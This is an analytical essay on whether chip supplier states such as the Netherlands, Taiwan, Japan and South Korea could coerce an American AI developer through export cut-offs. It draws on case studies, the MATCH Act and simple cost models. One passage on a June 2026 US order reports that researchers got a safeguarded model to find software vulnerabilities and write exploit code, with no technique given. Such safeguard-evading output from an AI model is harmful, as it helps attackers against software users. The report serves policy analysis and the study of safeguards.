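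The Dutch also gained time for ASML. Their controls came five months after the deal, and in September 2023 they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Based on the company's published machine sales, those shares imply that it earned about €4 billion more from China in 2023 than in 2022. ASML would have earned some of that anyway, because many of the machines needed no licence.

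Even the American claim of October 2023 may have helped the Dutch, because it let them tell Beijing that Washington had forced them. Interviewees also credited Rutte's personal attention, close cooperation with ASML, and a small team of Dutch officials who understood the technology.

Dylan nonetheless concludes that ASML provides little leverage on its own. The United States would not have restricted its own companies in October 2022 unless it expected this to hurt Chinese chipmaking, so those controls were hardly a concession made to win Dutch help. The two governments had also agreed the timetable in advance, which means much of the apparent Dutch delay was part of the deal. American officials had not agreed to the extra shipments and protested when they learned of them, and in January 2024 the Dutch revoked licences for two of the best models. Interviewees mostly agreed that the Netherlands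 would not have imposed its controls when it did without American pressure.

Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Some interviewees worried that using it would lead allies to design American parts out of their products, but the main reason interviewees gave for holding back was the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances. Several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder and sooner. No former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

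That is the most direct evidence available on how Washington sees the Dutch monopoly, and it counts against any plan that relies on that monopoly. The evidence is limited, though, because the Dutch do not appear to have threatened to withhold EUV machines from American or Taiwanese factories. American officials therefore had little retaliation to fear, and they might have answered very differently if a Dutch minister had made the threat. Former officials also have some reason to remember their restraint as a matter of principle. And the worry that allies would design out American parts was a worry about losing influence over ASML, so it gave the Dutch some protection even if nobody called it leverage.

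The talks also tested only whether the Dutch could keep selling, which ASML wanted too. The company joined calls with Dutch officials and negotiated alongside them. In a cut-off, the ministry would be asking ASML to give up sales, and the interviews suggest that the two could quickly come into conflict. The scale of the shipments to China in late 2023 surprised the Dutch government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in person. If ministers can lose track of machines their own licensing office approves, they would find it much harder to track the chips those machines make.

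### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties reopened the dispute in April 2026 by introducing the MATCH Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If an ally missed the deadline, Stanciuc explains, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment. The Netherlands and Japan would therefore keep their existing BIS exemption only if they matched the restrictions in time.

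The bill would restrict servicing and cover more DUV models than the Dutch controls do. China provides around a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent in case the restrictions come into force, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

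The Dutch government began by trying to reassure Congress. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains, hoping to show that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and needed no further restrictions. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reports that Dutch ministers also went to Washington that month to argue against the bill, for the second time in a short period. By mid-July American lawmakers were nevertheless moving to add three export control measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

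Reiners writes that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until a November scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters. The Dutch then became much blunter. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went too far because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips. Even if Congress adopted it, he said, "we will seek to prevent it from taking effect," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce the law and would work with the EU to limit its effects, including by considering countermeasures.

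Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch against the US MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, who joined by video, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The European Commission was already preparing for the bill to pass, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

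The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, as Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports.

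Meanwhile, American support was growing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three export control bills to the defence bill, which was the last approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). But by 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) also reports that Sjoerdsma planned two days of talks in Washington that week.

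If the bill is delayed or narrowed, the Dutch can claim some credit, since Gallego's objection resembles the one Sjoerdsma made in parliament, but they will have achieved this by lobbying. In the statements reported from late November and early December, Sjoerdsma, Jetten and Šefčovič appealed to sovereignty and to existing European controls, and none threatened to withhold EUV machines. The countermeasures remained unspecified. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument could also take longer to use than the 150 days the bill would give allies to comply.

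The bill might change Dutch behaviour even if it were loosely enforced. Reiners notes that the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, and that President Trump has tried to keep good relations with Beijing. Lax enforcement would spare ASML for a while, but if the Dutch government depended on that leniency, it would have a strong reason not to provoke Washington over an American AI firm.

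### Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025 the Netherlands acted against a single chip company, and China responded with a chokepoint of its own. The company, Nexperia, is based in Nijmegen and makes simple diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on emergency supplies for the first time, to stop Nexperia from moving production and knowledge out of Europe. This let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management for a year. The following week a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a court-appointed manager.

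The United States had put Nexperia's parent, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and a US rule on subsidiaries, published the day before the Dutch order, would have extended the listing to Nexperia. Dutch court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied having acted under American pressure.

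On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but it sent about 70 per cent of its output to a plant in Dongguan for packaging, so the ban stopped most of its finished parts from reaching customers outside China. Carmakers could not quickly test and approve replacement diodes. By the end of the month Honda had halted production at a factory in Mexico, and German manufacturers were warning of stoppages.

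Nexperia's Dutch managers had some leverage of their own. In late October they stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them, and the Chinese subsidiary began looking for Chinese wafers. But the halt did not help carmakers, who needed packaged parts.

China relented first, as part of a bargain with the United States. After President Trump met President Xi on 30 October, Beijing began to exempt some civilian orders from the ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November after talks with Beijing, calling this a gesture of goodwill. China welcomed the suspension but wanted him to revoke the order altogether.

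The suspension ended the Dutch government's control of Nexperia after seven weeks, but the dispute inside the company continued. The Amsterdam court's measures against Zhang, which rested on company law, stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run and kept him suspended. The Netherlands therefore got part of what it wanted, new management in Nijmegen, through a court that Beijing could not easily bargain with.

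The way this retaliation worked should worry a coalition facing an AI firm. Karremans was acting against a company on Dutch soil, under a Dutch statute, yet he had not secured the packaging step first. A Dutch minister who cut off an American firm would be exposed in much the same way, through ASML's light sources.

### Taiwan and South Africa

Taiwan suspended its chip restrictions on South Africa two days after announcing them, before they took effect. South Africa had pressed Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital, and in 2025 it reclassified the office as a commercial one. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan's trade authorities announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including chips, would require approval after 60 days. Taiwan's foreign ministry suspended the plan on 25 September because South Africa had offered talks.

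Taiwan's chip threat achieved less than its quick result might suggest. Taiwan settled for talks, and South Africa did not restore the office's old status in return. Carrying out the threat would also have done little economic harm, because South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan. South African officials pointed out that their country is a leading supplier of platinum-group metals such as palladium, which chipmakers need.

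The notice period is perhaps the part of Taiwan's approach worth copying. It gave South Africa two months to respond and let Taiwan drop the measure before any exporter lost a sale. A coalition that gave an AI firm the same notice would have the same chance to settle, but the firm could use the time to stockpile chips.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan's 2019 export controls lasted much longer than the other measures described here and changed the supply chain more. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 its trade ministry announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. Each licence could take 90 days to obtain.

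The chemicals were photoresist for EUV lithography, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, and fluorinated polyimide for flexible displays. In the first five months of 2019 South Korea had bought more than 90 per cent of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and about 44 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted export destinations.

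Japan made no official demands. Its ministers cited weak South Korean export controls and a loss of trust between the governments, and denied retaliating for the court rulings. Few people in South Korea believed them. The denial helped Japan defend the measure under trade law, but it left South Korea with no way to know what would get the measure lifted.

The effects on trade differed greatly between the chemicals. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019, and their annual value fell 86 per cent, from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Japan kept exporting photoresist, however. It approved the first shipment in early August 2019 and eased the licensing that December. In 2021, South Korea still got around four-fifths of its photoresist from Japan.

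South Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride much more easily than photoresist. Soulbrain expanded its production of the liquid form, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in 2020. For photoresist, Samsung turned to a Japanese-owned producer in Belgium, and in January 2020 the American company DuPont agreed to make EUV resist in South Korea. Samsung reportedly began using some South Korean EUV resist at the end of 2022, more than three years after the controls began. Liu's point that South Korea learned to do without its supplier is therefore largely right for hydrogen fluoride but only partly right for photoresist, which AI chips depend on more.

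Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix had to stop production for lack of the chemicals. South Korea's chip exports fell by about 26 per cent in 2019, but the decline had begun in December 2018, when memory prices were collapsing, so the controls explain little of it. Japan suffered some of the clearest losses. Operating profit at Stella Chemifa, a leading maker of hydrogen fluoride, fell by about a third in the year to March 2020. South Korean shoppers boycotted Japanese beer and clothes, and the number of South Korean visitors to Japan halved.

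South Korea retaliated by taking Japan off its own list of trusted destinations and complaining to the World Trade Organization. It also gave notice that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, then suspended the notice in November 2019 after the United States objected. Both countries were American allies, and Washington mainly wanted to keep them cooperating. Washington would be much less neutral if the target were an American company.

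The dispute ended in March 2023. South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a South Korean foundation pay the victims, which removed the demand on Japanese companies. Japan lifted the controls on the three chemicals within weeks, South Korea withdrew its complaint, and by July each country had put the other back on its list.

Japan therefore got roughly what it had wanted. I don't credit its chemical export controls with much of that, because they had stopped causing serious trouble by 2023 and Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Japan.

 

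### South Korean memory

South Korea has not used its memory chip exports as leverage, although officials have publicly raised the possibility. In August 2019, at the height of the dispute with Japan, deputy national security adviser Kim Hyun-chong said South Korean companies made over 70 per cent of the world's main type of memory, and that a two-month halt would disrupt the production of 230 million smartphones. A halt would have hurt Apple and every other phone maker as well as Japan, and deprived Samsung and SK Hynix of their main income during a slump.

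Other governments have instead tried to control who can buy South Korean memory chips. When China was investigating Micron in 2023, the United States reportedly asked South Korea to discourage its companies from filling any gap left by a ban on Micron. In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls on China to high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea. This is the most important restriction so far on the chips that give South Korea its leverage over AI firms.

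### Who gave way

| Measure | Target | Apparent aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch refusal of an EUV licence, 2019 | SMIC | Keep EUV out of China, at American request | SMIC never received the machine |
| Japanese licensing of three chemicals, 2019 | South Korean chipmakers | Relief from the forced-labour rulings | South Korea offered a settlement after almost four years |
| Dutch DUV controls, 2023 and 2024 | Chinese chipmakers | Satisfy Washington while limiting ASML's losses | The Dutch won some time, then complied |
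| Taiwanese chip limits, 2025 | South Africa | Protect the status of Taiwan's office | Taiwan suspended them after two days in return for talks |
| Dutch order on Nexperia, 2025 | A Chinese-owned firm in the Netherlands | Keep production and knowledge in Europe | The Dutch suspended it after seven weeks |

The two Dutch measures against Chinese chipmakers lasted, and both had American backing. The Dutch suspended their Nexperia order within weeks of Chinese retaliation. Japan kept its restrictions on South Korea for years without American support, but the two countries were of similar strength and both depended on American protection, and Japan let most of the photoresist through. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and governments may have made threats that nobody has reported.

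None of these measures had an American target. There is no public record of the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea, alone or together, withholding a chip input from an American company to change its conduct. They had an occasion to try in 2025, when the United States imposed tariffs on goods from all of them. Japan and South Korea responded by promising to invest $550 billion and $350 billion there, and in January 2026 Taiwan agreed to $250 billion of investment by its companies. Another occasion came that same month, when President Trump threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. EU governments discussed tariffs of their own and the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but the Dutch did not restrict ASML's exports in response, and Trump withdrew the threat within days.

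Supplier states' restraint in response to tariffs does not settle what they would do in the opening case, because an AI project they consider dangerous is a greater provocation. But there is no example so far of a foreign state cutting off an American AI firm's chips to coerce it.

The same states have been much more willing to act against single American companies through their own markets. In October 2017 Taiwan's competition authority fined the chip designer Qualcomm NT$23.4 billion (about $770 million) over its patent licensing. In a settlement ten months later, the authority accepted about an eighth of the fine, promises about how Qualcomm would negotiate licences, and $700 million of investment in Taiwan. South Korea's competition authority fined the company about 1 trillion won in 2016, and the country's Supreme Court upheld the penalty in 2023. Both authorities applied ordinary competition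 law to a company that earned a great deal from Taiwanese and South Korean customers.

This works less well on a company that doesn't need the market. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces without people's consent. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. Frontier AI firms do sell widely in Europe and Asia, so their position is closer to Qualcomm's than to Clearview's.

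## When the threat would be believed

An American AI firm threatened by supplier states would have no precedent to go by. Its managers would have to work out whether the states had more to gain by carrying out the threat or backing down, while the states worked out whether the firm had more to gain by refusing or giving in.

### Two conditions

Let T be the trade a supplier state would lose by imposing a cut-off, and R the retaliation it expects from the host state. Let H be the harm the cut-off would avert, which is the damage the state fears multiplied by the amount by which the cut-off lowers its probability. The state gains by carrying out its threat only if

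T + R < H

A government that backs down from a public threat also loses credibility, since others will take its next threat less seriously. That loss belongs on the right-hand side with H. The Dutch trade minister slightly increased what he would lose by backing down when he told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

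A threat is easy to believe when T and R are close to zero. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against losing its Swiss licence, and that it went into liquidation, although the Treasury never finalised the measure. The United States had almost nothing to lose by cutting off one Swiss bank, so MBaer had no reason to think the Treasury was bluffing.

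The firm's condition is the one given at the start. If it would lose L in a cut-off and C by doing as the states ask, it yields only if

(p − q) × L > C

where p is its estimate of the probability of a cut-off if it refuses, and q its estimate if it obeys.

The firm has to estimate both probabilities from the states' condition. It will put p high only if it thinks that T + R is less than H. Once it has obeyed, H shrinks to almost nothing while T and R remain, so a state that is losing a lot from its ban has a strong reason to lift it, and q is low. The firm will therefore doubt a threat to impose such a ban but readily believe a promise to lift it. If the ban does the state little harm, the threat is easier to believe, but the promise is harder to believe. TSMC could sell the firm's wafers to the next customer in the queue, so Taiwan would lose little trade by keeping the firm cut off for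 good, and the firm might suspect that it would.

### A Dutch example

Suppose the Dutch government threatens to stop all exports of EUV machines for a year unless the target firm admits foreign inspectors. Its ministers fear that the firm's project could end in a disaster that would cost the Netherlands €1 trillion, a little less than a year of its national income. The costs and probabilities in this example are illustrative.

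ASML plans to make about 85 EUV machines in 2027. At €200 million each, they would bring in €17 billion. But ASML could deliver many of them later, and part of the price goes to foreign suppliers, so suppose the lasting loss to the Dutch economy is €6 billion. ASML's suppliers would complain too. According to Dylan, ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

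Ministers then estimate what Washington might do.

| American response | Cost to the Netherlands | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on the rest of ASML's business | €20 billion | 50% | €10 billion |
| Tariffs on Dutch goods | €4 billion | 75% | €3 billion |
| Loss of American AI models for some months | €10 billion | 20% | €2 billion |
| Weaker military protection | €100 billion | 5% | €5 billion |

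R is therefore €20 billion, and T + R is €26 billion. The ban is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than

26 / 1,000 = 2.6 percentage points

That is a low requirement for a policy if the danger is real, and it would be lower still for ministers who also counted the harm to other countries. Cost alone would not make the Dutch threat a bluff.

The bigger problem is that a ban on new EUV machines takes about a year to reduce the supply of chips. If the firm expects to finish the dangerous system within that year, the ban hardly lowers the risk. Ministers would be paying €26 billion for little benefit, and the firm's managers can work that out too. If the system is still three years away and the ban would lower the risk by 5 points, H is €50 billion and the firm has good reason to take the threat seriously.

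Suppose the firm is worth $500 billion and would respond to the ban by outbidding other buyers for chips, at an extra cost of $10 billion. If admitting inspectors would cost it $4 billion, it will admit them only if p − q is more than 40 percentage points. If the Dutch instead ask it to delay a major release, which would cost $25 billion, it will refuse even if it is certain of being cut off.

A ban on finished chips would change this calculation. If the ban would cost the firm $300 billion, the firm should admit inspectors once p − q exceeds 1.3 percentage points, and delay the release once it exceeds 8.3. But Taiwan and South Korea would have to impose the ban, and they have more to fear from Washington than the Dutch do.

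### What Washington could do in return

Washington could use export controls to stop ASML from getting light sources from San Diego. This would do ASML little extra harm while the Dutch were withholding EUV machines anyway. Washington would do the damage by extending the controls to the lasers in ASML's DUV machines, and by keeping them in place after the Dutch had backed down.

Dylan describes a Dutch halt to EUV deliveries as "mutually assured destruction at best". Washington would face a similar problem if it responded by disrupting ASML. Boekestijn points out that disrupting the company would indirectly hurt Nvidia and Intel, whose chips depend on its machines, so Washington would probably prefer a response that did less damage to American companies.

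Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists four ways Washington might react if allies merely built up AI capacity together: tariffs under Section 232, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds; licence conditions on advanced chips; stricter terms in cloud contracts; and pressure through security relationships. A cut-off would be a much greater provocation, so supplier states should expect at least these responses.

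A tariff on lithography machines would mostly hurt Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona. Washington would do better to tax other Dutch exports, whose makers have no part in the dispute and would press their government to end it.

American officials have already linked chips to defence. During the talks over DUV machines, the US government "even put its support to Ukraine on the negotiation table", according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*. The Netherlands at least has European allies that would share the consequences.

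Japan and South Korea host American troops and rely on American nuclear weapons to deter China and North Korea. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States but buys most of its imported weapons there. Suppose Taiwanese ministers think losing American protection would be as bad as the AI disaster they fear. If a ban raises the chance of losing that protection by 10 percentage points, it must lower the chance of the disaster by more than 10 points to be worthwhile, even before they count lost trade. Chatham House similarly concludes that siding with a superpower can be the most rational choice for countries under acute threat.

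Washington could not easily threaten to abandon Taiwan completely, because a Chinese invasion would endanger the factories that make American chips. But a president could delay a weapons shipment, or say in an interview that he was not sure he would defend the island. Either step would do the United States very little harm, and leaders in Beijing would notice. The risk of such pressure is probably enough to keep Taiwan, and to a lesser degree South Korea and Japan, from acting against Washington's wishes except in an emergency.

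### The June 2026 suspension

Washington could also withhold AI itself, and in June 2026 it showed how quickly it can do so. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

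Their report prompted the 12 June order against foreign access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Every other model it tested, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration.

Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June, officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the order.

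In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more coding requests that are harmless. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

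The condition under which a firm gives in explains why Anthropic settled quickly. The cut-off had already begun, so the probability p was 1, and officials had said what would end it. The concessions were easy to make, partly because the company had been working with government testers for nearly two years. The loss L was large because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that either open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could have obstructed that sale.

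Foreign states could hope for a similar result if they asked for something similar, such as early access for their own testers, but they could not expect it if they asked Anthropic to stop training its best models. Anthropic also differed from the firm in the opening case because Anthropic obeyed its own government.

**As retaliation against a state.** The order did not single out any ally. Christakis argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and the loss of the models by American customers too supports him. But a supplier state has to plan for what Washington can do, whatever it intended in June. Many European politicians drew that conclusion at once. The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

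The EU then had to negotiate for access with the White House rather than the company. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

A ban aimed at one country would be easier to carry out than the June order. An AI company cannot tell a Dutch citizen in California from an American, but it knows which of its business customers are in the Netherlands. Washington has also targeted individuals. Chavez recounts that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after Washington sanctioned him.

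Shamir thought the June suspension did Europe little economic harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Fable and remained available, as did open models a few months behind. European governments had also not yet built American AI deeply into their public services. This depended on Washington restricting only one company. Later that month, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. If Washington withheld every leading American model, the Dutch would have to rely on models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese.

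Washington could also act faster, cutting off Dutch users within hours. The Dutch government might have to defend its own ban at home for a year without any visible results.

### Whether an indispensable supplier has leverage

Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), by Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, argues that a position like ASML's is worth having. They think Europe cannot make all its own chips and should concentrate on inputs that other countries cannot do without. In their view, this gives Europe influence when other powers need its help, since American controls on lithography in China work only if the Dutch cooperate. It also lets Europe threaten retaliation if someone uses a chokepoint against it, and gives countries that need European goods a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

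The AI boom has strengthened this argument. Chipmakers have nearly filled ASML's order book for the next two years, and every American AI company is counting on the chips those chipmakers will make. If Washington's retaliation prolonged a halt in deliveries, some of the country's richest companies would ask the White House to settle.

Casteels replies to Poitiers and Schenk that national governments, not the EU, decide on export licences, and that Washington prefers to deal with them one at a time. Control of ASML's monopoly therefore rests with the Netherlands, which would find it much harder to replace American markets and parts than the United States would find it to get around a Dutch refusal. Washington also has a legal advantage in its foreign direct product rule, which has no Dutch equivalent, and the Dutch have so far restricted ASML only under American pressure.

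Casteels also sees ASML's market as a weakness for Europe, because less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue comes from there. I find this less convincing. A supplier has leverage over customers who cannot buy elsewhere, and ASML's customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States are in that position. The small European market does mean the Dutch could not replace lost sales at home.

Others share Casteels' doubts. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj suggests that the Dutch have been pushed around more because they have ASML, which gave Washington and Beijing a reason to pressure them. Blackman reports in *ASML's warning for Europe* that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has warned that no region holds enough of the supply chain to get its way just by deciding who receives chips.

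The two sides disagree largely because they have different uses of the monopoly in mind. Poitiers and Schenk want Europe to be able to retaliate after someone else has cut it off, when part of the damage is already done and Europe has less to lose. Coercing an American AI firm would mean acting first and then facing all the American retaliation. For that purpose Casteels has the better argument, at least while the Dutch act alone and Washington supports the firm.

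Dylan's interviews with former officials led him to three conditions that a middle power must meet to have real leverage:

- It controls a chokepoint that leading powers cannot easily replace.
- Losing access would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- It can withstand escalation for as long as it needs to, including escalation into finance or security.

The Netherlands meets the replacement condition for EUV machines. It is harder to say whether it meets the cost condition, since the United States would lose more money but has a much larger economy. It probably fails the escalation condition. One interviewee told Dylan that using ASML as a weapon would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch have not been willing to show.

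The condition on cost seems too strict for the opening case. It makes sense in a dispute about money, where the side losing more usually gives in. But a state that fears a disaster should compare its losses with the disaster, not with its opponent's losses. In the Dutch example, ministers should accept a €26 billion loss to lower the risk by 3 points even if the ban cost the United States only €10 billion. A frightened government may therefore have more leverage than Dylan's conditions allow, provided it can survive the escalation.

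### Davidson's bargain

Davidson, writing for Forethought, proposes that middle powers bargain by helping the United States against China. Neither country can be sure of building superintelligence first, so the United States has reason to want its allies' chips, diplomatic support and armed forces. In exchange, the allies would insist on access to the best American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and on comparable access for their armed forces.

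They would need an alternative in case Washington refused, and Davidson thinks the only one is China. Ultimately, they would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. He concedes that no government would consider this today, but thinks opinion could change as people realise how powerful AI has become.

Davidson also worries that the United States might break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allied chips. He suggests giving the allies a way to destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. He wants middle powers to bargain early, because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

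This is a plan for dealing with a government, but a coalition could use the same bargain to ask Washington to restrain a firm. If the allies are already giving Washington something valuable, retaliation would put that help at risk, so R is lower than it would be with a sudden ban. The allies could also reduce their help in small steps and stop when Washington responded.

Turning to China suits some supplier states much better than others. The Dutch already want to sell more to China, and Boekestijn suggests secret talks with President Xi about exchanging some ASML machines for critical minerals. Taiwan makes the most important chips, but US officials would not believe this threat from Taiwan because carrying it out would arm the country most likely to invade the island.

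### How circumstances change the calculation

The Dutch example assumes that Washington backs the firm, that the Netherlands acts alone, and that other companies sell models nearly as good as the firm's. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time. The risk column gives the smallest fall in the probability of disaster that would justify the ban, and the last column gives the smallest p − q at which the firm would admit inspectors. Both are in percentage points.

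| Change | Dutch cost (T + R) | Fall in risk needed | Firm's loss (L) | p − q needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €26 billion | 2.6 | $10 billion | 40 |
| Washington is neutral | €8 billion | 0.8 | $10 billion | 40 |
| Washington wants the firm restrained | €3 billion | 0.3 | $300 billion | 1.3 |
| All four supplier states act | €16 billion | 1.6 | $300 billion | 1.3 |
| No rival can replace the firm's models | €44 billion | 4.4 | $5 billion | 80 |

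If Washington, the firm's host government, stays neutral, the Dutch still lose trade and the firm may still withdraw its models from them, but they face no other retaliation. The threat is then more credible but no more damaging to the firm, so a firm that can outbid its competitors for chips may still refuse to comply.

If Washington wants the firm restrained, it can support the Dutch demand on foundries and press American cloud companies to drop the firm. ASML would then lose almost no sales. This fits the record, since the Dutch controls that lasted were those Washington had asked for.

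A host state that wants to restrain a firm usually doesn't need foreign help, as the June episode showed. Supplier states would matter most if American officials wanted to act but kept losing in court or in Congress. Even then, a firm with enough support in Congress to block a law might also have enough to pass tariffs against the Netherlands. The opening case could therefore easily become the case in which Washington backs the firm, regardless of what the officials who had tried to restrain it wanted.

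**The number of supplier states.** When the Netherlands acts alone, it bears all the retaliation, while every country that fears the firm shares the benefit. Schenk (2026) makes this complaint about ASML's current export licences and proposes moving licensing decisions to EU level to spread the burden. The table assumes that joint action by the four supplier states would halve the retaliation each could expect. The reduction might be larger, since Washington could hardly punish all four without stopping its own supply of chips. The firm would also be unable to turn to Samsung or most of Micron's output as substitutes.

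The difficulty is keeping the coalition together. Each member would benefit from the ban even if it dropped out, and Washington could offer any of them a separate deal. If each of the four has an 80 per cent chance of holding firm, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

0.8⁴ = 0.41

A ban on finished chips could survive without the Netherlands or Japan, but it would need both Taiwan and South Korea. If each has an 80 per cent chance of taking part, the ban has a 64 per cent chance of holding. The 80 per cent figure is generous for Taiwan, which depends heavily on American protection.

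Governments can improve these odds by committing in advance. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes that the EU agree on a menu of retaliatory measures with pre-approved triggers, and set up a fund for companies hurt by export controls. The fund would lower the cost to the Netherlands, and the triggers would leave ministers less room to back down. The proposal is meant for cases where other countries restrict Europe's access to chips, so a coalition would have to adapt it to a dangerous AI project and extend it to three Asian governments. Shamir notes that channels for coordinating AI policy among middle powers barely exist.

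Washington might object to the coalition before its members had threatened anyone. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, on the American-led Pax Silica initiative. The draft warned that countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether anyone sent it, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all joined Pax Silica. Brookings thinks allies should not use their chip inputs to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would prefer that mutual dependence give both sides a reason for restraint.

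**Rival AI firms.** If no other company can replace the target's models, losing them would do the Netherlands far more harm. The table puts that harm at €100 billion instead of €10 billion, still with a probability of 20 per cent. The firm would also lose less in a cut-off, because its customers could not switch to another supplier. Both changes weaken the threat. But a ban on such a firm would avert more harm, since nobody else would be about to build the same system.

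A threat is more credible when the targeted firm has close rivals, because a supplier state can switch to another firm's models. It is also less useful, because a rival might well build the dangerous system soon afterwards. To prevent that, the states would have to threaten every leading American developer at once, and Washington would be much more likely to retaliate in defence of a whole industry than of one company.
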